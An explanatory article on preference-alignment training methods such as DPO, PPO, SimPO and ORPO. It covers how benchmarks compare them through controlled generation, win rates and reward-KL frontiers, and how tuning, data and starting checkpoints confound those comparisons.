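# Benchmarks for comparing preference-aligned language models

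## What preference alignment does and what the four kinds of test ask

Preference alignment is a stage of training in which a language model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one response as better. Developers use it to turn a model that writes fluent text into one that follows instructions, answers helpfully and declines dangerous requests. A dozen or more methods now exist, most of them closely related, and researchers compare them on four kinds of task: continuing a text in a given tone, summarising, chatting, and solving mathematics problems.

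### From pretraining to preference pairs

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. This gives it broad knowledge, but the text comes from people with varied aims and abilities. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

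In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect example responses and train the model to reproduce them, which produces the SFT model. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that this trains the model only on correct responses and gives it no signal about bad ones. Good examples are also expensive, and it is often easier to have people compare two answers than to have an expert write one.

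Preference training, or preference optimisation, uses those comparisons. Each one is a preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. In the original recipe, the SFT model writes both responses and human raters pick the better one. Now a strong language model often picks instead. UltraFeedback, an open dataset that appears in a large share of the papers on these methods, was built this way.

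A pair records which response won and nothing about why or by how much. To train on it, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and the probability that raters prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

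Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. The formula also assumes that preferences are consistent across pairs. If raters prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, it fixes the rate for A over C at about 78%. Real preferences may not fit this pattern. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

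A reward model is a network that estimates the hidden score. Developers usually take the SFT model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train it to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change it. A reward of 4.2 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the rewards for other responses to the same prompt.

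### The objective: reward minus drift

With a reward model in hand, the obvious plan is to push the language model towards high-scoring responses. The standard objective does this, with a brake:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model being trained and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen reference model, usually the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. To compute it, take the ratio of each response's probability under $\pi$ to its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, then average the natural logarithm of that ratio over responses sampled from $\pi$. If a typical response has become about 148 times as likely, the divergence is roughly 5 nats. The coefficient β sets the penalty per nat.

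The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and it is accurate only on text like its training data. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained a second reward model on its labels. Optimizing too hard for the second model's score can lower the gold score. The penalty also preserves variety, because without it the best policy in theory is to give the single highest-scoring response every time.

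### How PPO and DPO pursue it

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that optimises the objective directly. The language model writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training code subtracts β times the log-ratio between the current model and the reference model. PPO then adjusts the weights to make responses with a high net score more likely, and the loop repeats with new responses. Reinforcement learning is necessary because a response is a string of discrete tokens, and gradients can't flow back through sampling. The process is complex. By Xiao and colleagues' count, it keeps four models loaded: the one in training, the reference model, the reward model, and a critic that estimates how much reward to expect.

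Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets rid of the loop with some algebra. The objective above has a known solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

In words: take the reference model, multiply the probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. But the equation also runs backwards and gives the reward in terms of the model:

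$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^{*}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels. Substituting what remains into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(d_c - d_r)\big)\Big], \qquad d_i = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

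Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $d_c$ and $d_r$ are the log-ratios for the chosen and rejected responses, and the average is over the preference pairs. Training uses no separate reward model and no sampling. The gradient raises the likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model currently orders wrongly.

Before training, the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 3 nats and lowers that of the rejected response by 7. The gap between the log-ratios is then 10, multiplying it by β gives 1, and the loss falls to 0.31. The loss would also be 0.31 if training lowered the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 nats and that of the rejected response by 15. Lambert warns in *Lecture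 6* of a course on post-training that the gap can widen while the chosen response becomes less likely.

PPO and DPO optimise the same objective in different ways. PPO learns from text that the model has just written and penalises drift from the reference model at every step. DPO learns from a fixed set of preference pairs, and, as Raheja and Pochhi observe, its KL constraint holds only at the optimum, not during training. A larger β still keeps a DPO model closer to the reference model, but the same β may not produce the same drift in both methods. Dropping the reward model does not prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the problem in DPO and two related methods, at sizes from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters.

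### The other methods

Most later methods change a term or two of the DPO loss. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, set the formulas side by side, and the differences come down to this:

| Method | Main difference from DPO | Reference model in the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| IPO (identity preference optimisation) | A squared loss pulls the gap between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target, so the gap has no incentive to grow without limit | Yes |
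| KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) | Learns from single responses with a "good" or "bad" label and needs no pairs | Yes |
| ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) | Adds a term to the fine-tuning loss that favours the odds of the chosen response over those of the rejected one | No |
| CPO (contrastive preference optimisation) | Compares plain log-probabilities and adds a fine-tuning loss on the chosen response | No |
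| R-DPO (DPO with a length regulariser) | Adds a length term, so that a pair teaches less when the chosen response is the longer one | Yes |
| SimPO (simple preference optimisation) | Scores a response by its average log-probability per token and requires a set margin between chosen and rejected | No |

Best-of-N belongs in the same comparisons even though it doesn't change the language model's weights. It samples N responses from the SFT model and returns the one a reward model scores highest. It is a strong baseline, but using it in a product takes a lot of compute because every prompt needs N responses.

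Lambert thinks the choice among these algorithms matters far less than the base model and the data. If so, the true differences between rows of the table are small, and the results of a careless comparison will mostly reflect other differences.

### Why the training loss cannot pick a winner

Models trained with different methods can't be ranked by their final loss, because the losses are on different scales. DPO's loss starts at 0.69 and falls towards zero, IPO's is a squared distance from a target, and SimPO's doesn't involve a reference model.

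Even within a single method, a model can get worse as its loss falls. The loss is computed on pairs of responses collected earlier, while users see what the model writes now. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) explains that training can improve the ordering of two responses in the dataset while shifting probability towards bad responses that the dataset does not contain.

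This happens in practice. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia-2.8B, an open model, with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data and had GPT-4 judge 500 of its responses at intervals. Early in training, the responses improved as the loss fell. Later, as the weights moved further from their starting values, the responses got worse even though the loss on held-out pairs was still falling, so this was not ordinary overfitting. The result comes from one small model and one dataset, but Meng and colleagues saw something similar with SimPO. When they raised the required margin, the model ordered more held-out pairs correctly, while its results on a chat benchmark rose and then fell.

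Zhang and Ranganath found that lower training loss did accompany better results among PPO-type methods, which optimise a form of win rate directly. For DPO and its relatives, they advise choosing checkpoints by some other measure. The reward model's score is not a neutral measure either, since PPO and best-of-N both select for it.

### Win rates and judges

The usual replacement is the win rate: the share of prompts on which raters prefer the model's response to a fixed baseline response. As a formula, with $\pi_0$ for the source of the baseline responses, it is

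$$\text{win rate} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\; \mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)} \big[\, P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\, \big]$$

and 50% means parity with the baseline. Human raters are the gold standard, but they are slow and expensive, so most papers use a judge. A judge is a language model that gets a prompt and two responses and has to say which is better, or gets one response and has to grade it.

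Zhang and Ranganath make a strong case for win rate. They require any score based on preference data to rise when raters become more likely to prefer the response, and to weight prompts, responses and baseline answers by how often each occurs. They prove that only a win rate meets both requirements, whether it uses the original preference probabilities or probabilities rescaled without changing their order. The share of held-out pairs that a model orders correctly fails the second requirement, because the model might rarely write either response.

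The proof leaves many questions open, though. A win rate depends on the prompts, the baseline and the rater. It also measures only what raters prefer, so confident wrong answers can raise a model's win rate if raters like them.

### The four questions

**Controlled generation** tests measure how much reward a method gains for a given drift from the reference model. The researcher picks a task whose true reward a program can compute. In Rafailov and colleagues' version, the model continues the opening of a film review and a classifier scores how positive the continuation is. The same classifier labelled the training pairs, so its score is the true reward by construction. Plotting that score against KL divergence from the reference model shows both parts of the training objective, reward and drift. The better method gets more reward at the same divergence.

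Summarisation tests measure a model's win rate, which is how often raters prefer its summary to one that a person wrote. They rely on raters because no program can compute the quality of a summary, and older automatic scores such as ROUGE, which counts overlapping words, can track human preference poorly. The standard material is a set of Reddit posts, each with a human summary as the baseline.

**Do raters prefer the model's chat answer to a baseline answer?** Chat prompts can be about anything, and often no human reference text exists. Rafailov and colleagues' test uses the chosen response from the dataset as the baseline, while the later benchmark AlpacaEval 2 uses a GPT-4 Turbo response, so the same model could score 60% against the first and 15% against the second.

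**Does the model still solve problems with checkable answers?** The researcher tests the model on a set of problems, such as mathematics problems, before and after preference training. A program compares each final answer with the known one, so the test uses no judge or baseline response. A drop in the score is an alignment tax, meaning capability lost through alignment training.

Rafailov and colleagues combined the first three questions in 2023, when they tested DPO on film reviews, Reddit summaries and single-turn dialogue. From 2024 on, papers added larger chat suites and checks on reasoning. Meng and colleagues, for example, used AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, along with the tasks of the Hugging Face Open Leaderboard. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports results on the same three chat suites and accuracy on the mathematics sets GSM8K and MATH500. *GAW-PO*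 (2026) compares DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO, all starting from the same SFT model, on competition mathematics, code and general knowledge.

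## Making two alignment methods comparable before testing them

Starting every method from the same SFT model, as *GAW-PO* does, removes one difference between training runs. The runs can still differ in their preference pairs, tuning effort, number of training steps and how the finished models generate text. Some of these choices move a chat score by ten points or more, while the published gap between two leading methods is often under five.

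### The UltraChat and UltraFeedback recipe

Many papers share one training recipe, which Meng and colleagues adopted from Zephyr, an earlier open chat model. Researchers first fine-tune a pretrained model of 7 or 8 billion parameters on UltraChat, a public set of about 200,000 example conversations, then do preference training on UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 pairs. Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) still use this recipe in *LSC-DPO*, applying it to Llama 3 8B and the newer Qwen3 8B.

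Meng and colleagues call this the Base setup. It is transparent because anyone can inspect the data behind the SFT model. But that SFT model is weak, so any method has a lot of room to improve it, and the responses in UltraFeedback come from other models. A method that does well here may just be good at learning from text the model would not have written itself.

Their second setup, Instruct, starts from a finished chat model such as Llama 3 8B Instruct. For each UltraFeedback prompt, that model writes five new responses. A small ranking model, PairRM, scores them, and the best and worst become the preference pair. The starting model is stronger, and the pairs resemble what it writes. But outsiders don't know how the company trained it. Meng and colleagues could not tell whether the released models had been through only supervised fine-tuning or also preference training, so the experiment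 may measure the effect of a second round of preference training.

The starting model matters a great deal. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate, which uses a regression to correct for response length, is 26.0% for the Llama 3 starting model in the Instruct setup and 6.2% for the one in the other setup, before any preference training. That difference is roughly five times the gap between DPO and SimPO in either setup. The setups also use different preference pairs, so a higher score under Instruct can't be credited to the starting model or the pairs alone.

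A change to a method can help in one setup and hurt in another. Meng and colleagues gave DPO the length normalisation from SimPO, dividing each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response. With Mistral 7B, the length-controlled win rate rose from 15.1% to 21.0% in the Base setup and fell from 26.8% to 21.7% in the Instruct setup. They attribute the difference to a strong length bias in the Base pairs, whereas chosen and rejected responses in the Instruct pairs are about equally long. Testing in only one setup would have given a clear result that the other contradicts.

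### Training steps and decoding

Meng and colleagues tried batch sizes of 32, 64 and 128 and one to three passes over the data. They settled on a batch size of 128 and one pass for every method, which comes to about 480 updates on UltraFeedback.

Both methods need to have the same stopping point because scores don't always change smoothly during training. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a length-normalised form of DPO and tested it at several checkpoints. In one run, accuracy on a tool-calling task was 95.6% at one checkpoint, then 80.6%, then 89.4%, and 96.9% at the end. If a researcher picks the best checkpoint for a new method and the last one for the baseline, swings like these can make the new method look better than it is.

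Decoding settings control how the trained model turns its probabilities into text. The main one is temperature. At zero, the model always takes the most likely token, and higher values make its choices more random. For AlpacaEval 2, Meng and colleagues used temperatures of 0.7 for Mistral Base, 0.5 for Mistral Instruct and 0.9 for both Llama 3 setups. They chose the value for Llama 3 Base by trying five temperatures with DPO, then used it for every method. This is reasonable, and any bias favours DPO. The judge has to stay the same too, since Qu and colleagues got a different ranking when they re-judged old checkpoints with a newer judge.

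### How much tuning matters

For each method, Meng and colleagues searched four learning rates: $3\times10^{-7}$, $5\times10^{-7}$, $6\times10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$. For DPO they combined these with β values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. For SimPO they tried β values of 2.0 and 2.5 and six values of the required margin, from 0.3 to 1.6.

The β ranges for SimPO and DPO look far apart mainly because SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens. On a 200-token response, SimPO with β = 2 multiplies each token's log-probability by 0.01, and DPO with β = 0.01 does the same.

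The difference in size between the two searches is a bigger concern. A full grid has 12 combinations for DPO and 48 for SimPO. Scores are noisy, so the best of 48 runs will tend to beat the best of 12 even if the methods are equally good. Meng and colleagues tuned their baselines more carefully than most, and they warn that earlier work may have underrated how much tuning matters, but careful tuning doesn't make up for an unequal number of tries.

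Qu and colleagues show what a bad β does. They trained Llama 3 8B with plain DPO at five values and kept everything else fixed:

| β | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate (%) | 19.2 | 10.4 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 6.6 |

The SFT model scored 6.8%, so preference training at β = 0.80 brought no improvement on this measure. In the same paper's comparison of methods, DPO at β = 0.01 scored 19.2%, R-DPO 19.5% and SimPO 19.7%. Changing β therefore shifted the score by more than twelve points, compared with half a point for changing the method.

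The DPO loss explains the drop, because its gradient is weighted by $\sigma(-\beta m)$, where $m$ is the gap between the two log-ratios. When the gap reaches 5 nats during training, the weight is 0.49 at β = 0.01 but only 0.02 at β = 0.80. With the larger β, a pair therefore has almost no further effect on training after the model has changed slightly. A higher learning rate might have offset some of the drop, but Qu and colleagues held it at $5\times10^{-7}$.

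A new method can easily beat a badly tuned baseline. For example, a method that scores 17% would appear to double DPO's result at β = 0.10, which is within the range Meng and colleagues searched, but it would score lower than DPO at β = 0.01.

The learning rate can matter just as much. When Meng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with SimPO, raising the rate from $4\times10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ increased the length-controlled win rate from 38.8% to 53.7% but lowered the school mathematics score by about 20 points. Gemma 2 9B's win rate stayed between 71.0% and 72.4% at rates from $6\times10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$, so one model's sensitivity to the learning rate does not reliably predict another's.

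### Do better data and a stronger start shrink the gaps?

In a later run of the Llama 3 Instruct setup, Meng and colleagues replaced PairRM with a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, to choose the best and worst responses. DPO's length-controlled win rate rose from 40.3% to 48.2%, and SimPO's rose from 44.7% to 53.7%. Relabelling the responses therefore raised each method's win rate by more than the gap between the two methods.

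The evidence that the gaps shrank is mixed. SimPO's lead over DPO in raw win rate fell from 2.6 points to zero, and the Arena-Hard scores of DPO, IPO, R-DPO and SimPO moved closer together. But SimPO's lead in length-controlled win rate grew from 4.4 to 5.5 points because its responses were shorter, and the spread in raw win rate across all nine methods grew from about 13 points to 16. The gaps seem to have shrunk for the leading methods on measures that ignore length. The new run changed SimPO's β as well as the data, setting it to 10, far outside the original search range. Both runs also started from the same model, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of a strong starting model.

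### One-stage and two-stage methods under one protocol

ORPO is designed to skip the SFT stage. The fine-tuning term in its loss lets it train a pretrained model directly, and ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning) works in a similar way. Comparing either with DPO therefore mixes up the effect of the preference loss with the effect of DPO's extra SFT stage.

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) removed the fine-tuning term from ORPO and ASFT, ran both after an ordinary SFT stage, and added a β to each. With Llama 3.1 8B and UltraFeedback, the first two changes alone raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate from 14.8% to 24.1%, compared with 23.4% for DPO. ORPO scored only 13.4% when they added the SFT stage but kept the fine-tuning term, so the extra stage did not produce the gain by itself. ASFT improved less,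 from 14.5% to 16.4%. In a second experiment, which used UltraChat for the SFT stage, tuning β added another 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT.

They then compared eight methods, with at least six values of β for each and up to four learning rates. The best predictor of the score at 8 billion parameters was whether the loss was pairwise or pointwise. A pairwise loss, as in DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected scores. A pointwise loss, as in ASFT and three others, pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down separately. Of the 70 ways to split the eight methods into two groups of four, this one gave the largest difference on every metric. Within the pairwise group, the differences were small.

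Across six combinations of model and data, the best β ranged from 0.003 to 0.1 for DPO and from 0.5 to 20 for SimPO. DPO's best value with Llama 3.1 8B was 0.003, which is lower than any value that Meng and colleagues or Qu and colleagues tried on Llama 3 8B. DPO may therefore be somewhat better than it looks in those two papers. This search took about 651 GPU-days and was not perfectly even either, since it tried only one learning rate for SimPO at 8 billion parameters.

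ORPO's results show how much a method's performance can depend on the test protocol. On the UltraChat and UltraFeedback recipe with an 8B Llama model, ORPO scored 6.4% in Qu and colleagues' comparison, slightly below the SFT model. In Meng and colleagues' comparison, it scored 12.2%, about twice the SFT model's score. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested ORPO without its fine-tuning term and with a tuned β, and it was the best of the eight methods overall.

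### Do rankings carry over to larger models?

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports that the ranking of the methods flips as models grow. Li put every method into one codebase, so that two offline runs differ only in the loss function, and trained Qwen 2.5 Instruct models of 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters in about 240 runs. The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at the training problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, and the main test was accuracy on its 1,319 test problems.

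| Method | 1.5B, strict match (%) | 7B, strict match (%) | 7B, flexible match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Under strict matching, which accepts an answer only in the expected format, SimPO goes from last place to first. Under flexible matching, which is more lenient about format, it comes fourth at 7 billion parameters and DPO leads. SimPO's rise is therefore largely due to formatting. The order still changes with size, since SFT drops from first to last under both rules. The 3B results are hard to use because, before any further training, that model scored 10.7% under strict matching and 62.9% under flexible matching.

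SimPO's settings are a second problem. Li used β = 0.1 and a required margin of 0.5. Dividing the margin by β gives a required gap in average log-probability of 5 nats per token. In Meng and colleagues' four main settings, the required gap is between 0.12 and 0.8. Li's study therefore provides little evidence about how a well-tuned SimPO would rank at any size.

The same caution applies to Li's other main result. In 100 runs at 1.5 billion parameters, none of the alternatives in a set of 20 DPO-type losses beat plain DPO by a statistically significant margin, and SimPO was significantly worse. Li did not tune the losses individually, so the result is good evidence that changing only the loss rarely helps, but weaker evidence of how well each loss can perform when tuned.

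All of Li's 7B runs also used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights. LoRA made little difference at 3B, so it probably doesn't explain the change in order, but Li had no full-weight runs at 7B to confirm this.

Gorbatovski and colleagues offer the best evidence above 8 billion parameters. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on mathematical reasoning. DPO had the highest average score over six benchmarks at both sizes, with 30.2% and 32.8%, and SimPO had the lowest of the four main pairwise methods. The scores of the pairwise and pointwise methods overlapped at 7 billion parameters but not at 14 billion. They suggest that the choice of loss matters most when a task is moderately hard for the model, and that the gaps close when the task is very easy or very hard. If that is right, a much larger model trained on UltraFeedback might show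 smaller gaps than an 8B model does.

DPO stayed in first place when model size doubled once, in one model family and on one kind of task. IPO and ORPO swapped second and third place, and at 14 billion parameters ORPO was almost level with DPO. None of these studies tests models above 14 billion parameters. An 8B ranking is a reasonable way to choose which methods to try on a 70B model, but it is not enough to rule a method out.

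### A checklist for reading a paper's setup

- Find the starting checkpoint for each method and its score before preference training. Check whether a one-stage method had an SFT stage.
- Check who wrote the responses in the preference pairs, what chose the winners, and whether chosen responses are longer.
- Count the settings tried for each method, including the baseline. If the best β or learning rate is at the edge of its range, the search was too narrow.
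- Compare the DPO score with other papers that use the same model and data. A low one suggests poor tuning.
- Look for the same number of passes, the same batch size and the same rule for choosing the checkpoint.
- Confirm that all methods share a temperature, a judge and a rule for extracting answers.
- Note the largest model tested, and treat any claim about larger ones as a guess.

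## Testing controlled generation by reward and drift

Controlled generation tests compare the reward a method gains with its drift from the reference model, on a task where a program supplies the true reward. The standard task is writing positive film reviews.

### The IMDb test step by step

The usual model for the test is the procedure of Rafailov and colleagues, which uses IMDb, a public collection of film reviews:

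1. Fine-tune GPT-2-large, a model with 774 million parameters, on IMDb reviews. The result is both the SFT model and the reference model.
2. Take 25,000 review openings of 2 to 8 tokens. An opening as short as "I saw this film" leaves the reviewer's opinion open.
3. Sample four continuations of each opening from the SFT model and score them with SiEBERT, a ready-made sentiment classifier.
4. Form all six possible pairs from the four continuations, and mark the more positive one in each pair as chosen. This gives 150,000 preference pairs.
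5. Train each method on the pairs, after fitting a reward model to them for PPO.
6. Have the trained model continue a separate set of test openings. Average the classifier's scores, estimate the KL divergence from the reference model, and plot one against the other.

The classifier always labels the more positive text as preferred, so a pair scored 0.51 and 0.50 gets the same kind of label as a pair scored 0.99 and 0.01. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each text in the first pair would be preferred about half the time.

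The design is older than DPO. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used it in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) to check a reinforcement learning method before paying human raters. Their model read 32 to 64 tokens from a book and wrote the next 24. The reward came from a classifier trained on Amazon product reviews, and a simulated rater always chose the most positive of four continuations. Training with a reward model learned from 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices worked nearly as well as training with the classifier itself.

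Ziegler and colleagues also plotted reward against KL divergence. They relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, because a model that optimised the classifier's score without it would write nonsense. The drift axis is therefore a rough proxy for the text quality that the classifier does not measure.

### A frontier small enough to compute by hand

The reward-KL frontier is the highest mean reward that any model can reach at each level of drift. Suppose the reference model has only two possible continuations, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0, and writes each half of the time. The optimal policy multiplies each probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, which gives the good continuation the probability

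$$p = \frac{e^{1/\beta}}{e^{1/\beta} + 1}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = p \log 2p + (1-p) \log 2(1-p)$$

With β = 1, the good continuation appears 73.1% of the time, at a KL of 0.111 nats. With β = 0.5, it appears 88.1% of the time, at 0.328 nats. As β approaches zero, the frequency approaches 100% and the KL approaches log 2, or 0.693 nats. The gain per nat falls quickly, with the first 0.111 nats adding 23 percentage points and the last 0.365 adding only 12.

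With two continuations, every model that favours the good one lies on the frontier. Such a model can fall short of the frontier only when there are more continuations. Suppose the good and bad continuations each have two wordings that the classifier scores equally, and the reference model writes each of the four 25% of the time. A model that writes good text 73.1% of the time and uses both good wordings equally still has a KL of 0.111. If it always uses the same good wording, its KL rises to 0.618, but its reward stays the same. An inefficient training method can add drift without raising the reward in this way, for instance by making the model settle on a few stock phrases.

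On a real task, we can estimate the optimum's average reward by drawing many continuations from the reference model, weighting each by $e^{r/\beta}$, and taking the weighted average of their rewards. For a single prompt, the optimum's KL is this average divided by β, minus $\log Z$, where $Z$ is the plain average of the weights. In the two-continuation example with β = 1, this is 0.731 − 0.620 = 0.111. The estimate becomes unreliable at small β, when a handful of samples carry nearly all the weight. Ziegler and colleagues plotted an estimated optimum beside their PPO results, so readers can see how much reward a method missed, which a plot of only competing methods can't show.

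### DPO against PPO

Rafailov and colleagues carried out 22 training runs on the IMDb task and varied how strongly each method held the model back:

| Method | Setting varied | Values |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | β | 0.05, 0.1, 1, 5 |
| PPO | Target KL, in nats | 3, 6, 9, 12 |
| Unlikelihood training (raises the probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones) | Weight on the lowering term | 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 1 |
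| Fine-tuning on chosen responses only | Random seed | Not stated |

PPO has a target KL here because a fixed β doesn't guarantee a fixed amount of drift. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different KL values. Their remedy, which became common, is to adjust β during training, raising it by up to 2% per update when the KL is above the target and lowering it by up to 2% when the KL is below.

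Rafailov and colleagues measured the mean reward and mean KL on the test openings every 100 training steps until convergence. Each point on their plot is therefore a checkpoint, and a single run produces several points. Plotting these checkpoints shows more than plotting only the final models, since an early checkpoint from a weakly constrained run may do as well as the last checkpoint from a tightly constrained one.

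DPO had the highest reward at every KL value, even compared with a version of PPO that was trained on the classifier's own scores instead of a learned reward model's. This comparison is the most informative part of the experiment because errors in a reward model can't explain the result. PPO had the same objective as DPO and better information about the reward, so its lower reward at the same KL must be due to worse optimisation.

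It is less clear how much of the loss is due to PPO in general, because its results depend heavily on its many settings. Rafailov and colleagues tried two implementations with the true reward, one off the shelf and one with normalised rewards and further tuning. But four target values on one small model and one task are weak evidence of the best PPO can do.

### Comparing two clouds of points

Researchers often want to summarize a frontier, which is a curve, as a single number. In *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) counted points on the Pareto front. A point is on the front if no other point is better on reward or drift without being worse on the other. Their method, ODPO, changes the DPO loss so that the model has to separate the two responses in a pair by more when the classifier's scores for them are further apart. The loss therefore uses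 the size of the difference between responses, which ordinary preference pairs leave out.

They trained both methods at 14 values of β and sampled from each model twice, which gave 28 points per method. ODPO supplied all the points on the front with 5,000 and 10,000 preference pairs, and 66% with 7,500. ODPO's lead is consistent, but its share of the front doesn't measure the size of that lead. A method could supply every point on the front with a margin of only 0.001. The two samples from each model also capture only sampling noise, and a second training run might have given different results.

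The amount of data also affected the results. With 10,000 pairs, the KL was about ten times as large as with 7,500, and the rewards came close to their maximum. Comparing frontiers from two papers therefore requires checking both the number of pairs and the reward scale. Ziegler and colleagues used the classifier's log-odds, which have no upper limit. ODPO's reward runs from 0 to 2 with a gap in the middle, because it is one minus the probability of "negative" for negative texts and one plus the probability of "positive" for positive ones.

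### Where best-of-N falls

Best-of-N changes no weights, but choosing the best of N samples still changes the distribution of responses, so it has a KL divergence from the reference model too. The usual formula is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Let $u$ be the fraction of the reference model's output that a given response beats on reward. Best-of-$N$ selection multiplies the probability of that response by $N u^{N-1}$, because the other $N-1$ samples must all rank below it. The KL is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected responses. The average of $\log u$ over those responses is $-1/N$, so the KL is $\log N - (N-1)/N$.

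The formula is exact if ties never happen, meaning that no single response or score has a positive probability under the reference model. Otherwise it is an upper bound. The proof attaches a random number to each sample to break ties. The formula is then exact for the response and number together, and ignoring the number cannot increase the divergence.

Language models produce discrete text, so in practice the formula is always a bound. It is a tight one for long responses, each of which is very unlikely, when the reward model gives them distinct scores. It is loose when a few responses are common or many share a score. The two-continuation example is an extreme case:

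| N | Good continuation (%) | True KL | KL by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.0 | 0.131 | 0.193 |
| 4 | 93.8 | 0.459 | 0.636 |
| 8 | 99.6 | 0.668 | 1.204 |

Best-of-N is exactly on the frontier here, but the formula would make it look inefficient. The optimum at 0.193 nats is about 80%, so best-of-2 would appear to fall five points short. For N = 8, the formula gives more than 0.693 nats, the drift needed to always write the good continuation.

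When the formula is accurate, best-of-N comes close to the frontier. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, best-of-2 has a mean reward of 0.667 at 0.193 nats, and the highest possible at that drift is 0.676. But the number of samples needed rises steeply with drift. Best-of-128 reaches only 3.9 nats, and matching PPO's largest target in the DPO experiment, 12 nats, would take about 440,000 samples per prompt.

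### Estimating KL from samples

The exact KL divergence of a trained model is a sum over every possible text, so researchers estimate it. The simplest method averages the log-ratio over a sample of the model's responses. This estimate is right on average but noisy, and it can be negative even though the true KL divergence never is.

KL estimates can be very noisy, as the two-continuation example shows. At β = 1, the log-ratio is 0.380 for the good continuation and −0.620 for the bad one, so a single sample is always far from the true KL of 0.111. Ten samples give a negative estimate 27% of the time, and even with 100 samples the standard error is 0.044, or 40% of the true value.

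Many training libraries use a fix that John Schulman proposed in 2020. It adds a correction to each sample's log-ratio:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)} - 1$$

The correction averages to zero, so the estimate stays unbiased, and the sum is never negative. But the correction doesn't always reduce the noise. If training has made a response 1,000 times less likely, it will seldom turn up in a sample, but it adds 992 to the total when it does. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) shows that the variance of this estimator can be unbounded.

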